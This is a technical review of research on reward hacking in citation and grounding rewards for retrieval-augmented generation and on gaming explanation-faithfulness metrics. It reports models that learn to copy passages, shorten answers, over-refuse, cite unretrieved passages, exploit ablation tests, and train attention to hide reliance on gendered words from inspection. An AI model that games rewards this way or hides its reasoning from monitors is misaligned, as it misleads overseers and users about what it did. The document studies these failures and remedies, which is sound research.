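When the checker accepts copied sentences more often than sentences the generator writes itself, the reward R rises linearly with the share of copied sentences. For example, if the checker accepts 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the generator's own, R is 0.80 + 0.39 × 0.15, or about 0.86, when 39% of sentences are copied. Copying 73% raises R to about 0.91, even though the generator's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

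The real gap was at least as wide in relative terms as this example suggests. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four models, on four sets of questions, before any training. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the checker rejected authored sentences more often than copied ones, by a factor of between 1.8 and 8.1. The factor was below 4 in 13 of them. Human annotators also found more errors in authored sentences. In a collection of 131,087 sentences from RAG answers, 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, against 1.9% of copied ones. The checker is therefore right to prefer copied sentences, because a passage usually does support a sentence taken from it word for word. But a copied sentence doesn't show whether the model can summarise or combine passages without making mistakes.

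Among authored sentences, the checker accepted 91.4% of the third that most resembled a sentence in the passages and 74.8% of the third that least resembled one, so its preference does not start at the five-word cut-off. Even without training, picking the highest-scoring of the eight answers increased copying for every model and set of questions.

### What training did, and what each defence changed

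Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R, using GRPO and DPO. The table shows the results on ASQA. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released." for a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
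| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0% | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4% | 43.8% | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Under plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while exact match, the share of short reference answers found in the text, fell by 18 points. By the end of training, 81% of answers contained no sentence the model had written itself.

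Copying cannot account for all of the rise. The checker rejected 4.2% of the sentences that the untrained model copied on ASQA, so copying everything at that rate would have given a reward of about 96%, not 98.9%. The model must also have become more selective about which sentences to write. Because R is the share of sentences that are supported, an answer with three supported sentences and one unsupported one scores 0.75, and deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score to 1. One supported sentence also scores as well as ten, so the reward encourages short answers. The length correction in CTRL-RAG addresses the opposite problem.

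Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under the same training. It copied only 4.6% of its words, but its answers shrank to 7.6 words, and its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The answers received a reward of 99.8%, with an exact match of 0.5%.

The KL penalty, which holds the generator close to its original behaviour, kept copying at the original level on Qwen3.5-9B, but refusals more than doubled. The theory behind the penalty explains why it cannot remove shortcuts. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is

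π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( R(y) / β )

where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. Take two answers that were equally likely at first, one with a reward of 1 and the other with 0.9. At the study's setting of β = 0.04, the first becomes exp(0.1/0.04), or about 12, times as likely as the second, whether it earned the extra 0.1 by copying or by better writing. A stronger penalty shrinks both effects together.

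The copy penalty subtracted an amount proportional to the copied words, set so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. In the earlier example, this would remove the 0.15 advantage. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. The checker must have scored most of these refusals as supported, since the reward could not otherwise have reached 92%. Refusing is correct if the passages lack the answer, but across all models and question sets, 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

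DPO also increased copying, even when the researchers used only pairs in which both answers copied almost the same amount. A preference for better-supported answers was enough to make the model copy more of the passages' wording.

### Crediting each sentence separately

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected and 75.5% of the grounded ones, which Pham and colleagues define as authored, not empty, and supported by the passages. The training signal therefore barely separates copied sentences from grounded ones.

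Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores sentences instead of answers. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied or if the checker accepts it from the question alone. Otherwise its credit depends on the probability p that the checker assigns to its being supported:

credit = max( 0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5 )

The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at p = 0.75 and 1 at p = 1. ASC then applies GRPO's advantage formula to these credits, comparing each sentence with every sentence in the sampled answers to the same question.

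Take two answers of three sentences each. The first has two grounded sentences and one copied sentence, so its support reward is 1. The second has two grounded sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 0.67. If every grounded sentence earns full credit, the advantages are as follows:

| Sentence | GRPO on the support reward | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, first answer | +1 | +0.71 |
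| Copied, first answer | +1 | −1.41 |
| Grounded, second answer | −1 | +0.71 |
| Unsupported, second answer | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO would make the copied sentence more probable and the second answer's grounded sentences less probable. With ASC, a copied, empty or unsupported sentence always has the lowest advantage in its group, so training never favours it.

The main experiments covered four models and five sets of questions, three of which supplied no training examples. Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judged how many authored sentences contained errors, and a second checker counted the supported ones. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B. "Sentence reward" is a simpler method that scores each sentence for support but doesn't check whether it is copied or empty.

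| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |

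The copy penalty had the lowest error rate because the model seldom answered. ASC reduced errors and increased the amount of writing in all 20 combinations of model and question set. At the median, errors fell by 38% and the number of supported authored sentences rose by 46%. On Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO with a KL penalty had a lower average error rate than ASC (3.1% against 5.4%), but it refused 44% of questions.

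Removing parts of ASC brought the shortcuts back. Without the test for copying, the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, above the untrained model's level. Without the test for emptiness, errors on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement but found it smaller. They checked one authored sentence per answer for 250 ELI5 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered, and rejected 33.2% of the sentences before training and 24.8% after ASC. The rejection rate fell by a quarter, compared with 38% under Gemma's verdicts for the same model and question set.

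The benefit to readers is less clear. Two language models compared whole answers and preferred ASC's to the untrained model's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting each tie as half. They preferred ASC's answers to those of the model trained with the simple sentence reward 51.5% and 51.1% of the time. People were somewhat more favourable. In 75 pairs, they preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with 41 ties.

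ASC also made the models too willing to answer. Refusals earn no reward under ASC, so the trained models answered most of the questions that the original model had rightly declined. Across 181 pairs of an ASC answer and a refusal, the answer won only 32.3% of comparisons. The copy test compares strings, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored, although ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 combinations. Some applications need copying. GopherCite's quotations had to be exact so that readers could check them, and Pham and colleagues accept that a plain support reward suits such cases.

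### Citing more, and citing what was never retrieved

When a reward depends on citations, a generator can also change which sources it names, most simply by naming more of them. *SelfCite* showed this tendency when length balancing was left out. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a search agent that earns a reward if its cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer. Citing every retrieved document would meet this condition, so the reward also penalises irrelevant citations.

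If an evaluator counts citations without opening them, a generator can raise its score by adding fabricated ones. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied models answering without retrieved documents. The share of fabricated citations was 4.8% for models with only basic training and 56.7% after further training as assistants. A simple preference model trained only on surface features of citations favoured the assistants' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven, since the study did not vary the reward during training and the models may have been following the instruction to cite.

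Search agents might also raise their scores by citing passages they never retrieved. An agent retrieves only a few passages from a large collection, so a passage it didn't retrieve can still exist and may even support the answer. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of loophole before training an agent. Their audit changes one thing in a recorded session to introduce a violation, then recomputes the reward. If the altered session scores at least as well as the original, the reward does not discourage that violation.

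One audit tested a reward that adds up answer quality, grounding and correct formatting, then subtracts penalties for searching, invalid actions, length and seven warning flags. On 593 questions, deleting the searches or citing a nonexistent document always lowered the score, as it should. Replacing a citation with a real passage that the agent had not retrieved left the score level or raised it in 4.3% of cases. In the worst case, using the highest-scoring of up to eight replacements, the figure was 6.7%. On recorded sessions from four models, the worst-case figures ranged from 10.6% to 19.6%.

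The reward already had a flag for this violation, but it was one of seven sharing a total penalty of 0.55. It therefore lowered the reward by only about 0.08, while a swap could raise the total reward by as much as 0.81. Liu and colleagues added a separate penalty of 1.2 for citing anything the agent had not retrieved. After that, no swap succeeded on any of the 593 questions, which puts the true success rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. With a quarter of that penalty, the success rate was 4.0%.

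A larger set of penalties did worse than this single check, with a success rate of 3.4% in the worst case. One of the extra penalties deducted 0.8 if a citation was not among the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. Some original sessions had already incurred this penalty, and swapping in an unretrieved passage removed it. In one recorded case, the swap raised the original reward by 0.81. The single check deducted 1.2, which turned that gain into a loss of 0.39, but removing the extra penalty added 0.8, for a net gain of 0.41. An extra penalty is sure to help only if no violation can remove it. The larger set also penalised about a quarter of the sessions that had followed all the basic rules, partly because the annotators had not marked every useful passage.

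### Why the repair barely changed behaviour

Liu and colleagues then trained two agents under identical conditions, one with the original reward and one with the added check. On 256 questions from each of three datasets, the second agent's citation precision was 2.0 points higher, and its rate of unsupported citations was 1.7 points lower. Its exact-match accuracy was 1.4 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

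But the agent trained on the repaired reward did not cite unretrieved passages less often. It did so seven times, while the agent trained on the original reward never did so in 3,840 test answers. The violation occurred in only 18 of 58,368 training sessions, spread over seven groups of eight, so there was almost nothing to learn from.

GRPO's comparison within groups reduced the signal further, cancelling the penalty completely in two of the seven groups. The check therefore changed the advantages in five groups out of about 7,300. Each reward had only one training run, so the improvement in citations is hard to attribute to those five groups and could be ordinary variation between runs.

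The audit therefore found a fault in the reward that this agent did not exploit. The fault might still come up in a longer run or with a more capable agent. Fixing it beforehand is easy because the software only has to compare two lists of documents.

### Citation credit for missing the question

Adding two sound rewards together can also produce a bad result. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on the sum of a correctness reward and a citation reward. With equal weights, a correct answer with useless citations scores 1, the same as a well-cited wrong answer.

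In one example, the retrieved text contained the answer, Rob Davies. The trained model instead wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry and cited the relevant document. As in GopherCite's strawberry example, the response was supported by its source but did not answer the question.

The next table gives correctness and then citation quality, both out of 100. In the last column, the weights change during training.

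| Model and dataset | Before training | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ASQA | 52.1 / 57.9 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 63.9 / 89.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ELI5 | 22.2 / 39.0 | 18.0 / 44.6 | 23.5 / 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASQA | 45.8 / 54.7 | 60.0 / 90.3 | 66.1 / 93.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELI5 | 21.7 / 38.9 | 14.8 / 71.7 | 65.3 / 77.0 |

On ASQA, weighting correctness and citations equally improved both scores. On ELI5, where correct answers are harder to produce, citations improved but correctness fell. GRPO compares answers sampled for the same question, which helps explain the difference. If all of those answers are wrong, they differ only in their citation scores, so the model learns only about citing. This happens more often with harder questions.

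Yuan, Fan and colleagues recorded the process in more detail by training a model on mathematics problems, with rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a limited length. The model learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers, so within five training steps its total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers dropped from 26% to 9%.

Their remedy recalculates the reward weights during training. Each weight is proportional to the product of three factors, which grow when the reward lags behind the others, varies a lot, or has stopped improving. When citation scores are high and steady, weight shifts to correctness. In all four rows of the table, this gave better results on both measures than equal weights.

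The rise to 65.3 for Llama-3.1-8B on ELI5 needs a separate check. Huang and colleagues found that the top five passages for their ELI5 questions contained only 9.1% of the reference facts, and Yuan, Fan and colleagues supplied three passages per question. Most of the extra facts would therefore have had to come from the model's memory, and training on 800 questions is unlikely to have added much to it. An automatic checker grades correctness on ELI5, and training used the same measure as a reward, so the model may have learned to write text that the checker accepts too readily. Adaptive weights would not prevent this, because they rebalance the rewards without testing whether any of them is accurate.

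A gate like the one in CTRL-RAG is a simpler option. If only correct answers can receive citation credit, the description of the Department of Trade and Industry gets none. But the model then learns nothing from a group of wrong answers.

### Where the failures differ

A better checker would not have prevented most of the copying or the loss of correctness under equal weights, because passages do support the sentences copied from them and good citations are worth having. Both problems came from what the developers chose to reward. HERALD's reward, by contrast, included the right test but gave it too little weight.

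Some of these failures are also easier for a developer to notice than others. Copying and short answers lowered exact match from 45.5% to 27.6%, and the preference for citations lowered correctness on ELI5, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed both. Replacing a citation with a passage the agent never retrieved leaves the answer unchanged, so an accuracy test can't detect it. A developer would have to check the citation against the record of what the agent retrieved.

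The evidence that training causes these failures is also uneven. Copying increased in Qwen3.5-9B under both GRPO and DPO, and the study measured it over the course of training. Correctness fell in two models on one dataset, with a single run each. For citing unretrieved passages, most of the evidence comes from recorded sessions that researchers edited to include such citations.

All these rewards depend on the text of the answer, the sources it names and, for search agents, the record of what they retrieved. None of the remedies would detect a generator that answers from memory, in its own words, and cites a retrieved passage that happens to support the answer.

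## Can an explanation metric rise while the explanation gets no better?

Ablation should expose a generator that answers from memory and then cites a supporting passage, because deleting that passage leaves the answer just as probable. But this works only if the generator handles a prompt with a missing passage like any other prompt. Experiments on text classifiers show how much ablation scores can rise when a model handles inputs with deleted text differently, even though the explanations stay the same.

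### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two ablation tests that became standard for explanations that highlight part of a text. Write f for the model's confidence in the label it gave the full text x, and e for the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x)

These two metrics are the probability drop and probability hold from *SelfCite*, with plain probabilities instead of logarithms. Higher is better for both. DeYoung and colleagues subtract the sufficiency terms in the opposite order, so lower sufficiency scores are better in their version.

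A model might classify the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive with a confidence of 0.7, which falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words and to 0.6 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and sufficiency is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Adding the two cancels f(x), the confidence on the full review, and leaves f(e alone) − f(x without e), where e is the highlighted words. Since confidence ranges from 0 to 1, the sum cannot exceed 1.

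DeYoung and colleagues offered these formulas as a starting point and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### The same explanations with much higher scores

Both tests run the model on texts that no user would send, such as a review with its most informative words removed. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues exploited this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it.

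They trained a classifier, the case detector, to distinguish ordinary inputs from the fragments that the tests create, and placed it in front of the model. Ordinary inputs go to the original model, which predicts and explains as usual. If the detector detects a set of highlighted words, the system outputs a confidence of 1 in the matching label. If it detects a text with the highlighted words removed, the system outputs 0. For the film review, comprehensiveness becomes 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 and sufficiency becomes 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which add up to the maximum of 1.

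The table shows the scores before and after this change on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. LIME, like ContextCite, fits a linear model to the results of random removals. The last row gives the scores for highlighting words at random.

| Explanation method | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sum of both | BoolQ: comprehensiveness | BoolQ: sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
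| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

With the detector, random highlighting scored about twice as high on the reviews as the best real method did without it. The table's rows for random highlighting are identical for the two datasets, which may be a copying error, but random highlighting also reached at least 0.65 for comprehensiveness on three other datasets. The F1 score for ordinary inputs stayed the same on both datasets in the table, but it shifted by up to 1.5 points on two others, presumably because the detector mistook some ordinary inputs for fragments.

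Comprehensiveness rose more than sufficiency because it had more room to rise. On the reviews, the original model's average confidence was still 77.7% without the highlighted words, and the detector brought this below 5%. The original model's confidence was already 85.8% with only the highlighted words.

Hsia and colleagues built this system by hand and did not show that training would produce the same behaviour. But a generator could exploit a reward computed by deleting passages in a similar way if it learned to detect the deletion. The prompt may contain four passages instead of the usual five, or the numbering may jump from 2 to 4. Suppose a generator gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.8 with all five passages and 0.7 without the one it cites, for a leave-one-out score of 0.1. If it learns to give every answer a probability of 0.05 whenever a passage is missing, the score rises to 0.75,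 although it relies on the cited passage no more than before.

A differentiable loss could teach this behaviour directly. GRPO could produce it only as a side effect, because it updates the generator only on its responses to the full prompt. The probability of CTRL-RAG's responses without the key document falls steadily, which could partly be such a side effect.

### Low attention to words that the model uses

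A model can also learn to hide its reliance on particular words from anyone who inspects its attention. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 if these words get 90% of the attention and 0.1 if they get 10%, whether or not the model uses them.

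In the first task below, the model decides whether a biography describes a surgeon or another physician, and gender is a useful clue in the data. In the second, it identifies the person's gender. In the third, it judges whether a film review is positive. The whole review is forbidden, which leaves only an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For BERT, the attention figure is the highest of any head. All figures are percentages.

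| Task and model | Accuracy with the words deleted | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | under 0.001 |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.001 |
| Review, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
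| Review, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | under 0.01 |

The clearest evidence is accuracy in the gender task, where the BiLSTM got 63.3% right without the pronouns, so a model with perfect accuracy must still have been using them. The smaller model did lose accuracy on the reviews, which suggests that hiding the reliance requires spare capacity.

Pruthi and colleagues showed the highlighted biographies to three graduate students. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the trained attention, they thought it had influenced none, although accuracy was about the same. They also rated the misleading highlights nearly as trustworthy as the original ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

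The models kept using the pronouns in two ways. The BiLSTM copied information about each pronoun into the vectors for neighbouring words, so it could get that information by attending to the neighbours. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero, the BiLSTM still identified over 99% of genders correctly. A simpler model, which could not copy information between words, learned longer vectors for the pronouns to compensate for their small attention weights. Its accuracy fell to about 50% under the same test.

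The correction in *Atlas*, which multiplies attention by the length of the value vector, would detect the second method but not the first. Large language models mix information between tokens in every layer, so they can use the first method. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect, as Baker and colleagues found with written reasoning.

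### What the theorems on gaming prove

Researchers have also looked for tests that a model can pass only by explaining itself better. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examines explanations that a model writes in ordinary sentences. Its tests insert a word into the input and check whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the word. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to say how a caption about a teacher in a museum related to the claim that the teacher wanted the class to enjoy a field trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the verdict from neutral to contradiction, and the explanation mentioned the word. In another, adding "greyish" before "building" changed the verdict, but the explanation did not mention "greyish".

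The older Counterfactual Test considers only words that changed the decision and reports the share of them that the explanations mention. Call this share T, and let F be the share mentioned among the words that changed nothing. Siegel and colleagues propose a measure called phi-CCT, the correlation between changing the decision and appearing in the explanation. If k is the number of words that changed the decision divided by the number that did not, then

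phi-CCT = √k × (T − F) / √[ (kT + F) × ( k(1 − T) + 1 − F ) ]

Suppose that 20 of 100 inserted words changed the decision.

| What the explanations do | Mentioned, of the 20 that mattered | Mentioned, of the 80 that did not | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly mention words that mattered | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Mention half the words at random | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 |
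| Repeat the whole input | 20 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

(In the last row the correlation is strictly undefined, because every explanation mentions the word. By convention it counts as zero.)

Siegel and colleagues formalise this difference in theorems. They call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though the mentions of words in its explanations are statistically independent of those words' effects on its decisions. The Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable, because a model that picks labels at random and repeats its input as an explanation gets a perfect score. Phi-CCT is at most 0-gameable, since independent quantities have zero correlation. The same holds for an earlier version that uses the change in the model's probabilities. A fourth measure, F-AUROC, combines the values of T and F from explanations of several lengths. It is at most 0.5-gameable, and 0.5 is its lowest possible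 value.

The proofs assume that test examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, and they concern the expected score as the number of examples grows without limit. The independence condition matters most, because it means that the theorems exclude only strategies that contain no information about which words mattered. They don't rule out a high score for an explanation that is a bare list of words, or one that mentions only adjectives and adverbs, the only words the tests insert. They also don't cover inputs outside the test distribution. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained on both these metrics and human approval could report its reasons faithfully except where people would disapprove of them.

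Like leave-one-out scores, these tests also overlook duplicated evidence, because adding a second sufficient reason doesn't change the decision.

A guarantee that holds for a metric may not hold for a reward based on it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The phi-CCT metric is a correlation, which needs many examples, so the paper instead gave each explanation a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that changed the decision or omitted one that did not, and 0 otherwise. On one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's decision. A model like that could earn 98.6% of the maximum reward by never mentioning an inserted word, but its phi-CCT would be zero.

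A model that never mentioned the inserted words would earn only half the reward on balanced data, but it could earn the full reward if it also stopped reacting to those words. The trained models did not simply do this, since phi-CCT rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on question sets not used in training. Cheah and colleagues also measured whether explanations became shorter or copied more of the prompt, and report no sign of gaming.

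### Corrected metrics and familiar ablations

Another way to repair a metric is to have a separate model do the scoring. EVAL-X trains an evaluator to predict the true label from randomly masked texts, then tests whether it can recover the label from the highlighted words alone. This is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. In an extreme case, an explainer would highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. A classifier trained on these highlights could decode them perfectly, but the separate evaluator could not, so its accuracy would fall.

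Hsia and colleagues evaded detection by the evaluator using a simple word count. For each predicted label, they highlighted the ten words in the review most strongly associated with that label in the training data. The procedure used the model's prediction but nothing about how the model had reached it. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the model. That gap was too small to count as encoding under their 10% threshold, and with 100 words it almost vanished. They also trained copies of the evaluator and picked words by majority vote among the copies. This method escaped detection when it picked 50 or more words. Keeping the evaluator secret therefore offers little protection if anyone can train a similar one.

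Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, keep the original model but change its training. They argue that a model's response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance, such as its random initial weights. For example, suppose a model has learned the sentiment of single words, and a test replaces each word with a mask symbol. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask, which never appeared in its training data.

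Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a masked copy of every training example, with 50% to 95% of the words hidden and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets, but raised it on masked text by up to 22.9 points. It also lowered the explanation scores. On BoolQ, the best explanations found by random search scored 55.8 points for comprehensiveness with ordinary training and 31.6 with the masked copies. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had made high scores too easy to reach. But the scores may also have fallen partly because a model trained on masked text learns to predict from whatever words remain, so removing the important ones affects its predictions less.

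*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone changes the input, and only if the model was trained to handle changes of that kind.

For a retrieval system, the equivalent is to vary the number of passages during ordinary training, so that prompts with a passage missing are common. The method shouldn't be copied exactly, because keeping the same label when the deleted passage was the only one with the answer would train the generator to answer from memory. The target should instead be whatever the remaining passages support, or a refusal. The generator could still recognise shortened prompts after this training. The training helps mainly because giving odd answers to those prompts would now incur a training loss.

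### Training on one explainer and testing on another

If a gain is real, it should also appear on a measure that played no part in training. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. They estimated how much each word of the question influenced the answer and the explanation, and scored the explanation by the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates. They sampled five explanations per question and trained the model with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. For a sailing question that the model had answered with "windy", the highest-scoring explanation drew on "sails" and "windy", while the lowest-scoring one drew on "calm seas".

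Admoni and colleagues computed the influence of words with either LIME or a form of integrated gradients. Gains carried over to other sets of questions but not from one attribution method to the other. They infer that the methods measure different kinds of relevance. This is plausible, since the same untrained model's explanations averaged 0.18 under LIME and 0.42 under the gradient method on one dataset. But gains would also fail to carry over between methods if the model had learned the quirks of one method. A gain under both methods would have been much stronger evidence that the explanations had improved.

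Other studies also report partial transfer. Cheah and colleagues trained models on random words and tested them on phrases in which the user suggests an answer. Llama improved somewhat, but Qwen did not, and training on the phrases did not help either model with random words. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model to list its important words on one classification task raised its faithfulness scores on two others by 0.072 and 0.044. Models trained to give other kinds of explanation, such as rewriting the input so that the prediction changes, did poorly on new tasks.

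*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares tests of written reasoning. One test inserts a mistake into the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Optimising for this test had almost no effect on scores on another test, which cuts the reasoning short. The average change was −0.002, with an interval from −0.042 to +0.036. A developer should therefore expect some real gains to show up on only some tests, and should choose a second test that is relevant to the intended use.

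### An audit of eight scorers

The measures so far are meant to capture what a model used. Support scores also need checking, because a scorer that works well on one kind of answer may fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers against people's judgements of whether the cited evidence supported a sentence. It mainly used 1,610 examples from AttributionBench, which combines four datasets, and 2,150 from a separate dataset, HAGRID.

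The table shows four of the eight scorers, plus a language model acting as judge. Each figure is the chance that the scorer rates a supported sentence above an unsupported one, so guessing would score 0.5. BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in two texts. The entailment model was trained on a general collection of sentence pairs to judge whether one text follows from another, while MiniCheck was built to check claims against documents.

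| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.793 |
| Entailment model | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.800 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.918 | 0.878 | 0.794 | 0.731 | – |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but performed close to chance on LFQA, which has long answers. Long answers alone do not explain the failure, because the same model was also the best on HAGRID, which has long answers too. Doubling the amount of text the model could read did not help, although the evidence in LFQA is longer, averaging 321 words against 103 in AttributedQA. Ding and colleagues do not identify the cause.

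A support reward based on this entailment model would contain almost no information about support on questions like those in LFQA, but GRPO would still train the generator on it.

A scorer's performance on some datasets was a poor guide to its performance on another. The scorer with the best average on three of the AttributionBench datasets scored, on average, 0.172 below the best available scorer on the fourth. Using MiniCheck on every dataset reduced that gap to 0.044. Ding and colleagues recommend comparing scorers on human-labelled examples from the data where the developer will use them.

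The language model judge always scored above chance, and on ExpertQA it clearly beat the best automatic scorer, 0.731 to 0.618. On LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch it was behind the best automatic scorer. It also cost about 100 times as much and returned no usable score for 72 of its 480 examples. Counting each of those as 0.5 lowered its results slightly, to between 0.708 and 0.892. A second judge is no substitute for human labels. In a separate test on 160 examples, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately with people (about 0.47).

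### A reward that left the usual metrics unchanged

Ding and colleagues also trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on a grounding reward. The reward measured whether the evidence supported each sentence, whether that support disappeared when the evidence was removed, how much of the evidence the answer covered, and how firmly it stated its claims. They then compared the trained models with the originals on 948 ASQA questions.

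| Model | Exact match: before → after | Citations per answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.299 → 0.297 | 1.05 → 1.04 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.377 → 0.381 | 1.83 → 1.83 |

Training changed the wording of 89.9% of the smaller model's answers, but neither change in exact match was statistically significant. These results are consistent with better grounding, a gamed reward, or rewording that made no difference. Ding and colleagues do not claim that grounding improved. They did not keep a record of rewards during training or check whether the citations supported the answers. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, copying under a support reward lowered exact match, but a steady exact-match score is not evidence that the reward was not gamed.

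### How to tell a real gain from a gamed one

Suppose the prompt for the question about Germany's capital contains passage A, which names Berlin, passage C on the city's nightlife, and a third passage on German railways. Training raises A's leave-one-out score from 0.2 to 0.6. The table shows two generators that could produce this result. One has come to rely on A, while the other gives a low probability to any answer when a passage is missing from the prompt. Every row except the last shows the probability of "Berlin".

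| Prompt | Before training | Relies on A | Reacts to a missing passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three passages | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A deleted | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C deleted | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A replaced by an irrelevant passage | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
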